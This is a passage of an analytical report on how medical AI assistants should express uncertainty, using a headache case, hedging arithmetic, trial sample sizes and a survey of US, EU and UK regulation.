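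*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Webster, Virmani and colleagues, 2025) describes four studies at Google with a total of 163 participants. In a randomised, blinded comparison, people rated an assistant that asked for context as more helpful, more relevant and better tailored to their concerns than an ordinary one. These ratings are opinions, and an assistant could ask pleasant questions without giving better advice. But the questions are meant to fill a real gap, since the teacher doesn't know that her blood thinner matters.

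A question is worth asking if two plausible answers would lead to different advice. The assistant should therefore ask about the time of the scan, but it probably doesn't need to ask today which side of the head hurts. The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI's published guidance on how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user sends a blurry photograph of a pill bottle and asks what the pills are for. The model should ask for the name of the medicine. Guessing ibuprofen or refusing to answer would violate the guidance.

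The exception is an emergency. Someone with crushing chest pain should first read that they need an ambulance, and the questions can wait.

Webster and colleagues found that participants valued being asked questions even when the answer came several turns later. But people in a study may be more patient than someone in pain, and users who want an answer may give up if they only get questions. It is therefore safer to give a provisional answer and ask at the same time, as OpenAI also recommends in most cases. Physicians disagree more about requests for context than about hedging, so the pass criterion uses a list that doctors agree on before anyone sees the answers.

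#### Naming the dangerous possibility

The American parents reacted better to a doctor who named possible diseases than to one who was simply "not sure". Friedemann Smith and colleagues cite research on delayed cancer diagnoses in which patients had felt dismissed when a GP didn't explain what else might be causing a symptom or what to do if it persisted. Neither finding involves AI, but an assistant could produce a ranking of possible diagnoses. *Medical Model Synthesis Architectures* (Collins, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system, still a proof of concept, in which a language model retrieves the relevant medical knowledge and a separate probability model uses it to weight the possible diagnoses.

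Doctors don't have to list every conceivable risk, and an assistant shouldn't have to either. A reasonable rule is to mention a risk only if it would change what a careful doctor does next or tells the patient to watch for.

This requirement will frighten people, most of whom don't have the dangerous condition, and it might send too many of them to hospital. Healthcare in Europe's *New LLM prompting strategy boosts AI accuracy in healthcare advice* reports that AI often recommends emergency or professional care by default. But an assistant can name a danger without sending everyone to hospital. One that can write "a bleed is very unlikely, and this is how you would notice one" has a better basis for telling people to stay at home than one that can only write "see a doctor". The same article describes a prompt modelled on human intuition that helped ChatGPT recognise when patients could safely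 look after themselves, so developers can change the default. They would still have to count needless hospital visits as errors, as well as missed bleeds.

#### Saying what to do and by when

*The Shared Safety Net Action Plan (SSNAP)* traces safety-netting to three questions that the GP Roger Neighbour wanted doctors to ask themselves: what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. The answers give patients the time limit, warning signs and next step they need. "Your headache should ease by tomorrow evening" is useful because the patient then knows when to start doubting the diagnosis.

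Sources differ on when doctors should give safety-netting advice. According to *Safety netting in routine primary care consultations*, clinicians agree that it belongs in high-risk situations, such as when the diagnosis is uncertain or could lead to serious complications. Friedemann Smith and colleagues recommend it whenever there is uncertainty, even if the risk appears low. Their rule suits an assistant better, because it hasn't examined the patient and can't easily judge which cases are low-risk. The assistant can leave the advice out when someone only asks a general question, such as what a CT scan is.

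Nobody has shown that safety-netting reliably brings the right patients back, so it should be tested in trials. Advice attached to every answer could also become as easy to ignore as a disclaimer. The advice is too vague if it would fit an answer about a sore shin as well as one about a headache. For a headache, "go back if your neck becomes stiff" is specific enough, but "see a doctor if it gets worse" would fit almost any complaint.

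#### Giving numbers

The main support for using numbers comes from the leaflet trials, in which people who read words overestimated the risks far more than people who read numbers. A number also needs a reference group. "A 10% risk" could mean one in ten people with this symptom, one in ten who have the operation, or a 10% increase over something else. Friedemann Smith and colleagues found that patients trusted a clinician more when the risk reflected their own risk factors, not just those of the population. An assistant often doesn't know those factors, so it should say whom the figure describes and not imply that it has calculated a personal risk. When no good figure exists, it should say so and not offer one.

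OpenAI's guidance seems to discourage giving patients numerical risks. By default, its models should express uncertainty in ordinary language and avoid percentages and confidence intervals unless someone asks for them. This is sensible for a model's confidence in its own answer, because users interpret "85% confident" in several incompatible ways. But a patient needs to know what share of people with a normal scan still have a bleed, and that is a fact about patients, not a measure of the model's confidence. OpenAI separately allows ranges for quantities the model is unsure of. The guidance would be clearer if it stated that the default against percentages doesn't cover medical risks.

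A more serious problem is that the model may get the number wrong, as older chatbots did with "common". A number is therefore acceptable only if it matches its source.

#### Putting the doubt in the right place

The case for selective warnings rests partly on logic, since a warning on every answer doesn't show which answers are uncertain. Experiments with lay users have had mixed results. The first-person hedges that Kim and colleagues tested made people more accurate even though they were placed at random, while the more detailed displays that Villavicencio and colleagues tested did not.

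The requirement could also backfire if readers assume that every sentence without a hedge is safe. To prevent this, a developer should let the model make a type of claim without a hedge only if tests show that it rarely gets such claims wrong. The acceptable error rate should be lower for drug doses than for the usual length of a cold. When the whole answer depends on a single assumption, the assistant needs to state its doubt only once, at the start.

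#### Giving grounds

Friedemann Smith and colleagues report that patients considered advice trustworthy when it was endorsed by an organisation they respected, such as the NHS, and that this also spared them internet searches that made them more anxious. For AI, Microsoft advises designers to make answers easier to verify, and the small U-Lens study supports this. Emergencies are again an exception, because the assistant should tell the user to call an ambulance without taking time to find a citation.

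Justifications can also mislead, as long explanations and sources that users did not open did in the experiments with lay users. A short condition that users can compare with their own situation is therefore more useful than a long argument. Users need no medical knowledge to check a condition such as "This changes if your scan was more than six hours after the pain began." Clinicians can check more, and the system that Collins and colleagues propose lets them check the most, because they can inspect its probability model.

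#### The same confidence for everyone

Several studies have looked at whether models change their answers when the medical facts stay the same. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changes in gender and style of language altered models' treatment recommendations more than clinicians'. *This Treatment Works, Right?* (2026) compares models' answers to questions such as "Does this treatment work?" and "Does this treatment not work?" when both come with the same trial evidence. Users can also insist on an answer in subtler ways than repeating it. For example, one set of prompts in *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) tells the model that novice physicians have already ruled out an option that is correct.

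A user who writes in short, plain sentences may need a simpler explanation, but it should still contain what they need in order to act. *MIRA* (2026) calls the failure "underinformative simplification", meaning a fluent answer that drops or weakens details such as thresholds, timelines, risk limits and next steps. For example, the teacher's answer fails if it mentions only that "early scans are better" when the nurse's answer includes the six-hour cut-off for the scan.

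A patient's wording should affect the assistant's answer only when it carries medical information. "The worst headache of my life" should get a more urgent answer than "a bit of a headache". Insistence may also be evidence, since a patient who won't accept "probably a migraine" may have noticed something they haven't put into words. The assistant should then ask what they have noticed. If its confidence changes, it should be able to name the new fact that changed it.

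### The headache, answered well and badly

The teacher wrote, "Had a terrible headache yesterday, scan was normal, still hurts. Is it a migraine?" The following reply is very cautious but poor.

| Poor reply to the patient | Requirement met |
|---|---|
| "I'm an AI and can make mistakes, so please check with a professional." | None; it would fit any question |
| "Headaches have many possible causes." | None; it names no cause |
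| "Yours may well be a migraine, which can last up to three days." | Part of 3; it leaves out the dangerous possibility |
| "Your scan was normal, so you don't have a bleed." | None; it is certain about the claim that most needs a hedge |
| "See a doctor if it gets worse." | Part of 4; it gives no sign and no time limit |

A grader who counted expressions of doubt would score this reply quite well. The two risks in the better reply below come from the made-up example used earlier for this case. A real assistant would have to take them from a study.

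| Good reply to the patient | Requirement met |
|---|---|
| "Call an ambulance now if you have a stiff neck, confusion, weakness, trouble speaking or a second sudden, severe headache." | 4 |
| "It could be a migraine, but I can't tell yet, because your message leaves out three things that matter." | 1, 6 |
| "Did the pain reach its worst within five minutes, how long after it began was the scan, and do you take a blood thinner?" | 2 |
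| "A harmless headache is much more likely, but the dangerous possibility is a bleed around the brain." | 3 |
| "Among people with a sudden, severe headache and a normal scan, between 1 in 900 and 1 in 90 turn out to have a bleed." | 5 |
| "The risk is lowest if the scan was within six hours of the pain starting (British guideline linked)." | 7 |
| "If the pain came on suddenly and the scan was later than that, or if you take a blood thinner, go back to the hospital today." | 4, 7 |
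| "Otherwise, see your GP if the pain hasn't eased by tomorrow evening." | 4 |

The eighth requirement can only be checked by comparing replies. If the teacher had added "I'm sure it's just a migraine", the reply should still have given the same risks and the same advice about going back.

The good reply is more than three times as long as the poor one, and a worried person may stop reading, so the most urgent sentence comes first. The next reply can be much shorter. If the teacher answers that the pain came on suddenly, that the scan was two hours later and that she takes no blood thinner, the range narrows to 1 in 900, and the assistant needs only to repeat the warning signs and the time limit.

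Now suppose a GP asks the assistant about her: "45-year-old, sudden severe headache yesterday, CT normal, still in pain. Migraine?"

| Poor reply to the clinician | Requirement met |
|---|---|
| "Migraine (70% confidence)." | Part of 3; it doesn't explain the other 30% |
| "A normal CT makes serious causes unlikely." | None; it names no cause and gives no number |
| "Clinical correlation is advised." | None; it would fit any patient |

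| Good reply to the clinician | Requirement met |
|---|---|
| "I can't exclude subarachnoid haemorrhage without the time from onset to CT." | 1, 3 |
| "Was it under six hours, and does she take an anticoagulant?" | 2 |
| "After an early CT, about 1 in 900 patients with this presentation still has a bleed; after a late one, about 1 in 90." | 5 |
| "If it was late, refer her today; lumbar puncture is the usual next test (guideline linked)." | 4, 7 |
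| "A benign headache is still most likely, but CT can also miss an arterial dissection or a venous sinus thrombosis." | 3, 6 |
| "Neck pain, a new neurological sign or another sudden headache would justify imaging the vessels today, even after an early CT." | 4, 7 |

The clinician's version names two additional dangerous conditions, a tear in an artery wall and a clot in the veins that drain the brain. A GP can look for signs of them and arrange a scan. Those frightening names would add little for the teacher, because her version already lists the warning signs that mean she should go back. Nobody has tested these replies on patients or doctors, and a doctor who specialises in headaches would probably improve the wording.

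### Published guidance and proposals

#### OpenAI and Microsoft

Several of the requirements overlap with OpenAI's Model Spec. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI wants its models to express uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does, and to do so more explicitly when the stakes are high. It also wants the factual parts of an answer to stay the same however the user phrases the question. On medical topics, it wants answers to include a concise disclaimer, a recommendation to seek professional help, or both, where appropriate. The eight requirements allow disclaimers, but a disclaimer alone doesn't satisfy any of them.

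OpenAI ranks outcomes from a confident right answer, through a hedged right answer, no answer and a hedged wrong answer, down to a confident wrong one. The order seems right, but it doesn't settle when to hedge. Suppose, for illustration, that the five outcomes are worth 1, 0.8, 0, −1 and −3 points, and that the answer has a probability *p* of being right. A confident answer then beats a hedged one when

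*p* − 3(1 − *p*) > 0.8*p* − (1 − *p*)

which works out at *p* above about 91%. A hedged answer beats no answer when *p* is above about 56%. If a confident mistake costs 10 points instead of 3, the order of the outcomes stays the same, but the model should now hedge unless it is about 98% sure. A developer therefore has to decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and the answer will be different for a missed bleed and a misidentified rash.

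The Model Spec also has a medical example, in which a user gets dizzy and can't see after standing up too quickly, and asks what is wrong. OpenAI rejects the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" (a drop in blood pressure on standing). The approved reply explains that this is the typical cause, lists what can bring it on, and recommends a doctor for "sudden, frequent, or severe dizziness". It is much better, but it would fail at least two of the eight requirements. It doesn't ask which medicines the user takes, though it lists medicines as a common cause, and it sets no time limit. The warning signs are also hard to apply, because someone who briefly can't see might wonder whether that is already severe.

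OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as a target that the company's models don't yet fully meet. It lists calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques.

Microsoft's advice is narrower and more cautious. *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", based on the experiment by Kim and colleagues. It warns that such measures can backfire and advises designers to test them with their own users. The warning applies especially to Microsoft's *Uncertainty highlighting*, which suggests marking words that a model gave a low probability. The later experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues tested much the same idea on medical questions and found that it increased agreement with wrong answers.

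#### Proposals for humble AI

Researchers have also proposed giving AI systems something like humility. *Learning from AVA* (2026) summarises an earlier approach, Humble AI, which combines scepticism about the system's own claims with curiosity about what it doesn't know, and notes that much of this work is still conceptual or limited to narrow uses.

The most developed medical version is BODHI, by a group based at MIT. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with an imaginary system that reads a 78-year-old's chest X-ray. The system gives a 72% probability of fluid in the lungs, plus or minus 11 points, and adds that its training data came mostly from younger patients, which is a good example of naming the reason for a doubt. Its output also includes "You might know something I don't", which is true of every patient and so works like a disclaimer.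 Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues themselves warn against "self-abasing hesitation" that makes a system less useful.

Their proposal sorts cases by complexity and by stakes. The system asks questions when a case is complex, defers to a human when it is dangerous, and escalates when it is both. MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes a later version, in which the system compares its confidence with the available evidence and, if it is too confident, asks for the tests or history that would resolve the doubt. This resembles the requirements to ask for missing facts and to say what would change the answer. But the check depends on the model's assessment of its own certainty, and even GPT-6 Sol was very confident in most of its wrong answers on MetaMedQA.

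According to The Brighter Side's *MIT researchers look to create a more ‘humble’ AI*, the later version chooses between four stances based on confidence and complexity. If it no longer considers stakes separately, the teacher could be worse off than under the first version. Her message looks simple, so a model that was confident she had a migraine would "proceed and monitor". Under the first version, the possibility of a fatal bleed would have been enough to bring in a human, however confident the model was.

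The researchers tested the later version on 200 cases from HealthBench Hard, a difficult part of OpenAI's benchmark. HealthBench grades only written answers, so a better score wouldn't show that doctors make better decisions with the system. MIT Critical Data's *BODHI Framework* links to the group's public code, which hospitals could try on their own cases.

A general instruction to be humble can also make an assistant less accurate. *Accurate but Not Humble* (2026) added a one-sentence humility prompt to AI agents facing conflicting information. On BrowseComp, a set of non-medical web search questions, GPT-5 escalated 28 percentage points more often, but its accuracy fell by six points. The eight requirements are for particular facts and instructions rather than a humble attitude, so they may reduce accuracy less, though nobody has measured this. A developer who found a similar loss of accuracy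 would have to weigh it against the errors users caught because the assistant expressed doubt better.

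## How to test an assistant against the requirements

An assistant could meet all eight requirements and still leave its users no better at deciding what to do. A developer therefore needs three stages of testing: scripted cases that clinicians score, randomized experiments with users, and monitoring after release.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, is considering a similar sequence and asked for comments in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, summarises the proposal in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026). A device would first undergo up to ten kinds of laboratory test, one of which covers calibration, uncertainty and when to defer to a clinician, followed by checks in increasingly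 realistic clinical settings and then monitoring. The tests would apply to the finished product, which matters because a company's own instructions to a model can change how often it expresses uncertainty.

| Requirement | Scripted cases | User experiments | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the doubt and its cause | Is the stated cause the true one? | Can users say what is in doubt? | Do real answers still name it? |
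| 2. Ask for missing facts | Does it ask for each fact on the list? | Do users supply them? | How often do users leave without answering? |
| 3. Rank causes and name dangers | Does it name every danger on the list? | Do users know which danger remains? | Which dangers did it miss? |
| 4. Give a next step, deadline and warning signs | Are they specific to the case? | Do users choose the right action and time? | Do users seek care in time? |
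| 5. Give numbers | Does each match its source? | Do users estimate the risk correctly? | Are any figures out of date? |
| 6. Attach doubt to the right claim | Are hedged claims wrong more often? | Do users reject wrong claims and keep right ones? | How often are unhedged claims wrong? |
| 7. Give checkable grounds | Does the source support the claim? | Do users catch errors by checking? | Do the links still work? |
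| 8. Keep confidence consistent | Does tone alone change it? | Little to add | Does it change after an update? |

### Scripted cases

Before anyone sees the assistant's answers, clinicians write down for each case the dangers an answer should name, the facts it should ask for and how soon the patient needs care. Some cases, such as a question about what a CT scan is, should need no hedging, so that an assistant can't pass by hedging every answer.

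A fixed script stops working once the assistant asks a question. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* points out that a new model may respond differently, which changes what the user says next. Instead, an actor or a second AI can play the patient from a fact sheet. The teacher's sheet would include the blood thinner, and the actor would mention it only if asked.

To test whether confidence follows the evidence, researchers send pairs of messages that differ in one respect.

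| Change to the teacher's message | What should change in the reply |
|---|---|
| "The scan was two hours after the pain began" becomes "twelve hours after" | The risk, the urgency and the next step |
| "I take no medicines" becomes "I take a blood thinner" | The urgency and the next step |
| She adds "I'm sure it's just a migraine" | None of these |
| She writes the same facts in short, misspelt sentences | None of these |
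| She sends exactly the same message again | None of these |

An assistant that gave everyone the same answer would pass every tone pair, and one that reacted to everything would pass every evidence pair, so a developer has to report results for both kinds of pair. The last row measures chance variation. If the advice on urgency differs in 4% of exact repeats and 10% of tone pairs, tone accounts for only about six of those ten points. Before testing, clinicians should check that the two wordings in each tone pair carry the same medical information.

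Two clinicians should then score each reply without knowing which assistant wrote it. Physicians often disagree about such criteria, so the results should include how often the graders agreed. The results should also include a separate score for each requirement, because an assistant can miss a bleed and still get a good total score.

According to Innolitics, the FDA's paper proposes that graders be independent of both the device's maker and the model's developer, even when the grader is a language model. A model can grade thousands of replies cheaply, but clinicians still need to check a sample of its grades. Researchers should also keep some cases secret, because published ones may be in a model's training data.

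Testers can use scripted cases to check what the assistant writes, and can score its calibration where it states its confidence. Neither method measures what a worried person does after reading the reply.

### Experiments with users

Researchers could randomly assign people to one of four groups: no AI, an AI that never hedges, the same AI with a hedge on every answer, and the same AI with hedges only on doubtful answers. Participants would read a case and decide what the patient should do. Researchers need the group without AI to tell whether the assistant helps at all.

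The primary outcomes should be decision accuracy (the share of decisions that match the clinicians' answer), overreliance, and underreliance. Accuracy alone can obscure changes in reliance. For example, marking doubtful words in red made people accept more right answers but also more wrong ones.

Trust and worry are poor primary outcomes because it isn't clear whether they should rise or fall. Trust should fall if the assistant is unreliable, and worry should rise if the patient may have a bleed. Studies should still report both, since a slight improvement in accuracy wouldn't justify wording that badly frightened patients. Timely care-seeking is closer to what matters than any of these outcomes, but studies using imaginary cases can measure only what people intend to do, and dangerous conditions are too rare for most trials with real patients to measure care-seeking well.

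### When hedging helps

On a yes/no question, a user can be right by accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. If the AI is right with probability *p*, then

user's accuracy = *p* × agreement with right answers + (1 − *p*) × (1 − agreement with wrong answers)

Hedging tends to lower both kinds of agreement. The effect on accuracy is therefore

accuracy gain = (1 − *p*) × fall in agreement with wrong answers − *p* × fall in agreement with right answers

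Suppose hedging every answer cuts agreement with wrong answers from 60% to 40% and agreement with right answers from 95% to 90%.

| AI's accuracy (*p*) | Gain from rejecting wrong answers | Loss from rejecting right answers | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 points | 2.5 points | +7.5 points |
| 0.8 | 4 points | 4 points | 0 |
| 0.95 | 1 point | 4.75 points | −3.75 points |

A hedge that helps users of a poor system can harm users of a good one, because a good system gives them few wrong answers to reject. In the 2024 experiment, the AI was right half the time, and hedges cut agreement with its wrong answers by roughly 15 points. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a fall of only 0.8 points in agreement with right answers would cancel the benefit. The experiment was much too small to detect such a fall, so it can't show whether hedges help users of current systems.

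The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. At 95% accuracy, hedging every answer would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than 4.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That may be true of a possible bleed but is unlikely for a mild rash. Hedging also helps less when there are more than two options, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may choose another wrong one.

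The formula applies to any group of answers, with *p* as the accuracy of that group. In this example, the assistant should hedge groups of answers that are right less than 80% of the time and leave the others alone. Suppose it gives 10,000 answers, of which 500 are wrong, and it can pick out 775 doubtful ones, of which 300 are wrong. If it hedges only those, users reject 60 more wrong answers and about 24 more right ones, a net gain of 36 correct decisions. If it hedges all 10,000, users reject 100 more wrong answers but also 475 more right ones, a net loss of 375. (This assumes that hedges don't affect how people treat the unhedged answers, which earlier experiments give some reason to doubt.)

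### How many people a trial needs

For a comparison of two percentages, *a* and *b*, the usual formula for the number of answers in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] ÷ (*a* − *b*)²

The 1.96 sets a 5% risk of a false positive, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

Responses from the same participant tend to be alike, so 20 responses from one participant give less information than one response from each of 20 participants. Researchers allow for this by multiplying *n*, the number of responses they would otherwise need, by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of responses per participant and *ρ* is the correlation between them. Suppose *ρ* is 0.2 and each participant sees 20 answers from the assistant, 19 right and one wrong.

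| Outcome | No hedges | Every answer hedged | Answers per group before adjustment | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with wrong answers | 60% | 40% | 95 | 95 |
| Agreement with right answers | 95% | 90% | 432 | 105 |
| Decision accuracy | 92.25% | 88.5% | 966 | 232 |

Testing three primary outcomes creates three chances of a false positive. If the researchers correct for this by dividing the 5% risk by three, the largest group size rises from 232 to about 310. A trial with four groups would then need about 1,240 people, plus replacements for dropouts.

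Selective hedging is much harder to test this way. It raised accuracy by only 0.36 points in the example, and a trial would need about 20,000 people per group to detect that. Both groups would see identical wording whenever the assistant doesn't hedge, so most of their responses wouldn't help measure the hedge's effect.

A cheaper trial would analyse only the doubtful answers. Users would judge 73.7% of them correctly without hedges and 78.4% with them. To detect that difference at the usual significance threshold, 313 people per group, each judging 20 doubtful answers, would be enough. Participants should also see some ordinary answers, or they will soon learn that this AI is often wrong and become warier than real users. Those answers would also give a rough check on whether hedging some answers makes people trust the rest too much.

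FDA asked for advice on sample size, among other subjects. According to Innolitics, the agency accepts that some clinical checks may be too small to measure effectiveness in the traditional way.

### Monitoring after release

Real users ask about things that no test writer thought of, and the model may change while they are using the assistant. A company that builds its assistant on another firm's model might not know about an update, but it can rerun the scripted cases every night and investigate when the replies change. Innolitics proposed this approach to the FDA in 2024.

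Reruns will miss new kinds of question, so clinicians also need to review a random sample of real conversations, with names removed. They should look most closely at answers without hedges, where an error is most likely to go unnoticed. If reviewers find no errors in *n* random answers, the true error rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. Three hundred error-free answers therefore suggest a rate below 1%, but the company would need 3,000 to suggest a rate below 0.1%, which may be a reasonable standard for drug doses.

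Reviewers can judge whether the advice was sensible, but the conversation rarely shows what happened to the patient. The company could ask users what happened a week later, though people who are very ill or have lost faith in the assistant may not reply. Linking conversations to medical records, with users' consent, would give better evidence of how many people with a dangerous condition got care in time and how many others made a needless trip.

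FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device in return for more monitoring later. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly favours this, arguing that a study before launch tests only one version of a model in one group of people. The argument holds for rare errors that no affordable trial could find, but monitoring detects harm only after someone has been exposed to it. An assistant that fails the headache pairs shouldn't reach patients, even with a promise of later monitoring.

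### Who should set the pass marks

*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that American healthcare providers want developers held responsible for safety and performance, because developers are best placed to evaluate their own tools. That is a good reason for developers to pay for the tests and run them, but not for them to set the pass mark, since a company with a launch date has an interest in setting it low.

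When a question has no single correct answer, the FDA's paper suggests comparing the assistant's answer with either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or the answer of "a median clinician in practice". Digital Health Insights notes that it is unclear how comparison with an average clinician would fit with legal liability or reassure patients.

The median clinician is also a low standard for some of these requirements. Most of the British hospital doctors in the headache case did not admit that they had no clear explanation or that the scan could miss a bleed. An assistant could do better than most of them and still falsely reassure the teacher. The best systems already outperform physicians at diagnosing hard cases, so a standard of "as good as a doctor" would let a company release something much worse than the technology allows.

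A panel would be better if it includes patients. Clinicians know which conditions a careful doctor would rule out, but the pass mark also depends on how many needless hospital visits are worth one bleed found in time. That depends partly on what people will put up with, and it is patients who have to make the visits. The regulator could then approve the panel's marks before testing starts. Some items, such as naming a dangerous condition that hasn't been ruled out, should be compulsory, so that a high score elsewhere can't make up for failing them.

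### What regulators require

No law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom specifies how a medical chatbot should express uncertainty. Existing rules mostly concern medical devices, and much of the detail about uncertainty is advice.

| | Binding now | Binding later | Advice or proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | Medical device law, with an exemption for some clinicians' software | | FDA's January 2026 guidance and August 2026 discussion paper |
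| EU | Medical device law; parts of the AI Act | AI Act duties for high-risk systems, from December 2027 and August 2028 | |
| UK | Medical device law, including monitoring duties | | The National Commission's recommendations |

#### United States

American law exempts software that supports clinicians' decisions from device regulation if it meets four conditions. The most relevant is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

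FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026) explains how the agency interprets these conditions. FDA recommends that software show clinicians what is known and unknown about the patient, including any missing or corrupted inputs. It also recommends that developers describe in plain language how they tested the software and identify any patient groups in which its performance is untested or highly variable. The guidance isn't binding, so a company may use another method, but one that wants the exemption has a strong reason to follow the recommendations.

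FDA doesn't extend the exemption to software for urgent decisions, because clinicians would have too little time to check the recommendation. It warns that time pressure increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestion. A tool for deciding whether the teacher has a bleed might therefore count as a device. A tool that assesses a photograph of the red shin would also count, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, and FDA treats any image analysed for a medical purpose as a medical image.

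Software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition of a device, although FDA has chosen not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. The status of general chatbots is less clear. *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that FDA's August paper doesn't settle which generative AI functions are devices.

That paper goes further than the guidance on uncertainty. According to Innolitics, it would count both false confidence about contested or outdated information and sending everyone to an emergency department as safety failures. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction wouldn't stop FDA from treating it as one. But FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026, and RAPS's *GenAI* reports more than 500 responses with conflicting advice.

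Few, if any, generative AI products have been through the existing process. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* counts about 1,450 authorised AI devices and finds no sign that any of them is generative. Innolitics reports that FDA cleared one generative device, UpDoc, in December 2025. The two sources may classify UpDoc differently, since Innolitics describes it as a conversational layer around a fixed medical protocol.

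#### European Union

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, is binding, but its most relevant duties don't apply yet. Makers of high-risk systems will have to state each system's accuracy and known limitations. They will also have to design it so that people can oversee it, override it and stay alert to automation bias.

The EU postponed these duties with an amending law that came into force on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those for triaging emergency patients, have until December 2, 2027. AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. Until then, makers of medical devices must still follow the EU's older device law.

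Some duties of the AI Act already apply. Providers of systems that generate text must mark their output as artificial. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, gives December 2, 2026 as the deadline for systems already on the market by August. Like a disclaimer, the mark is the same on right and wrong answers, so it doesn't help readers tell which are right.

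#### United Kingdom

In Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are much older than today's chatbots, apply to software that counts as a medical device. Since June 2025, makers have had stricter duties to monitor devices in use and report serious incidents. In a call for evidence that drew 761 responses, 73% of respondents thought the current framework was insufficient to ensure safety and performance, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026).

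The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up a commission to suggest a better approach. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) describes the commission's recommendations, published on September 10. New models would start with a restricted authorisation, like a learner driver's, and receive a fuller one if they performed safely under close supervision. Monitoring would continue as long as the device was in use, and the public could look up safety information about it. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the commission's technology group, said monitoring should include honesty about a system's uncertainties, so patients and clinicians can judge when to question it.

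These are recommendations to the government, which has yet to announce which of them it will adopt.
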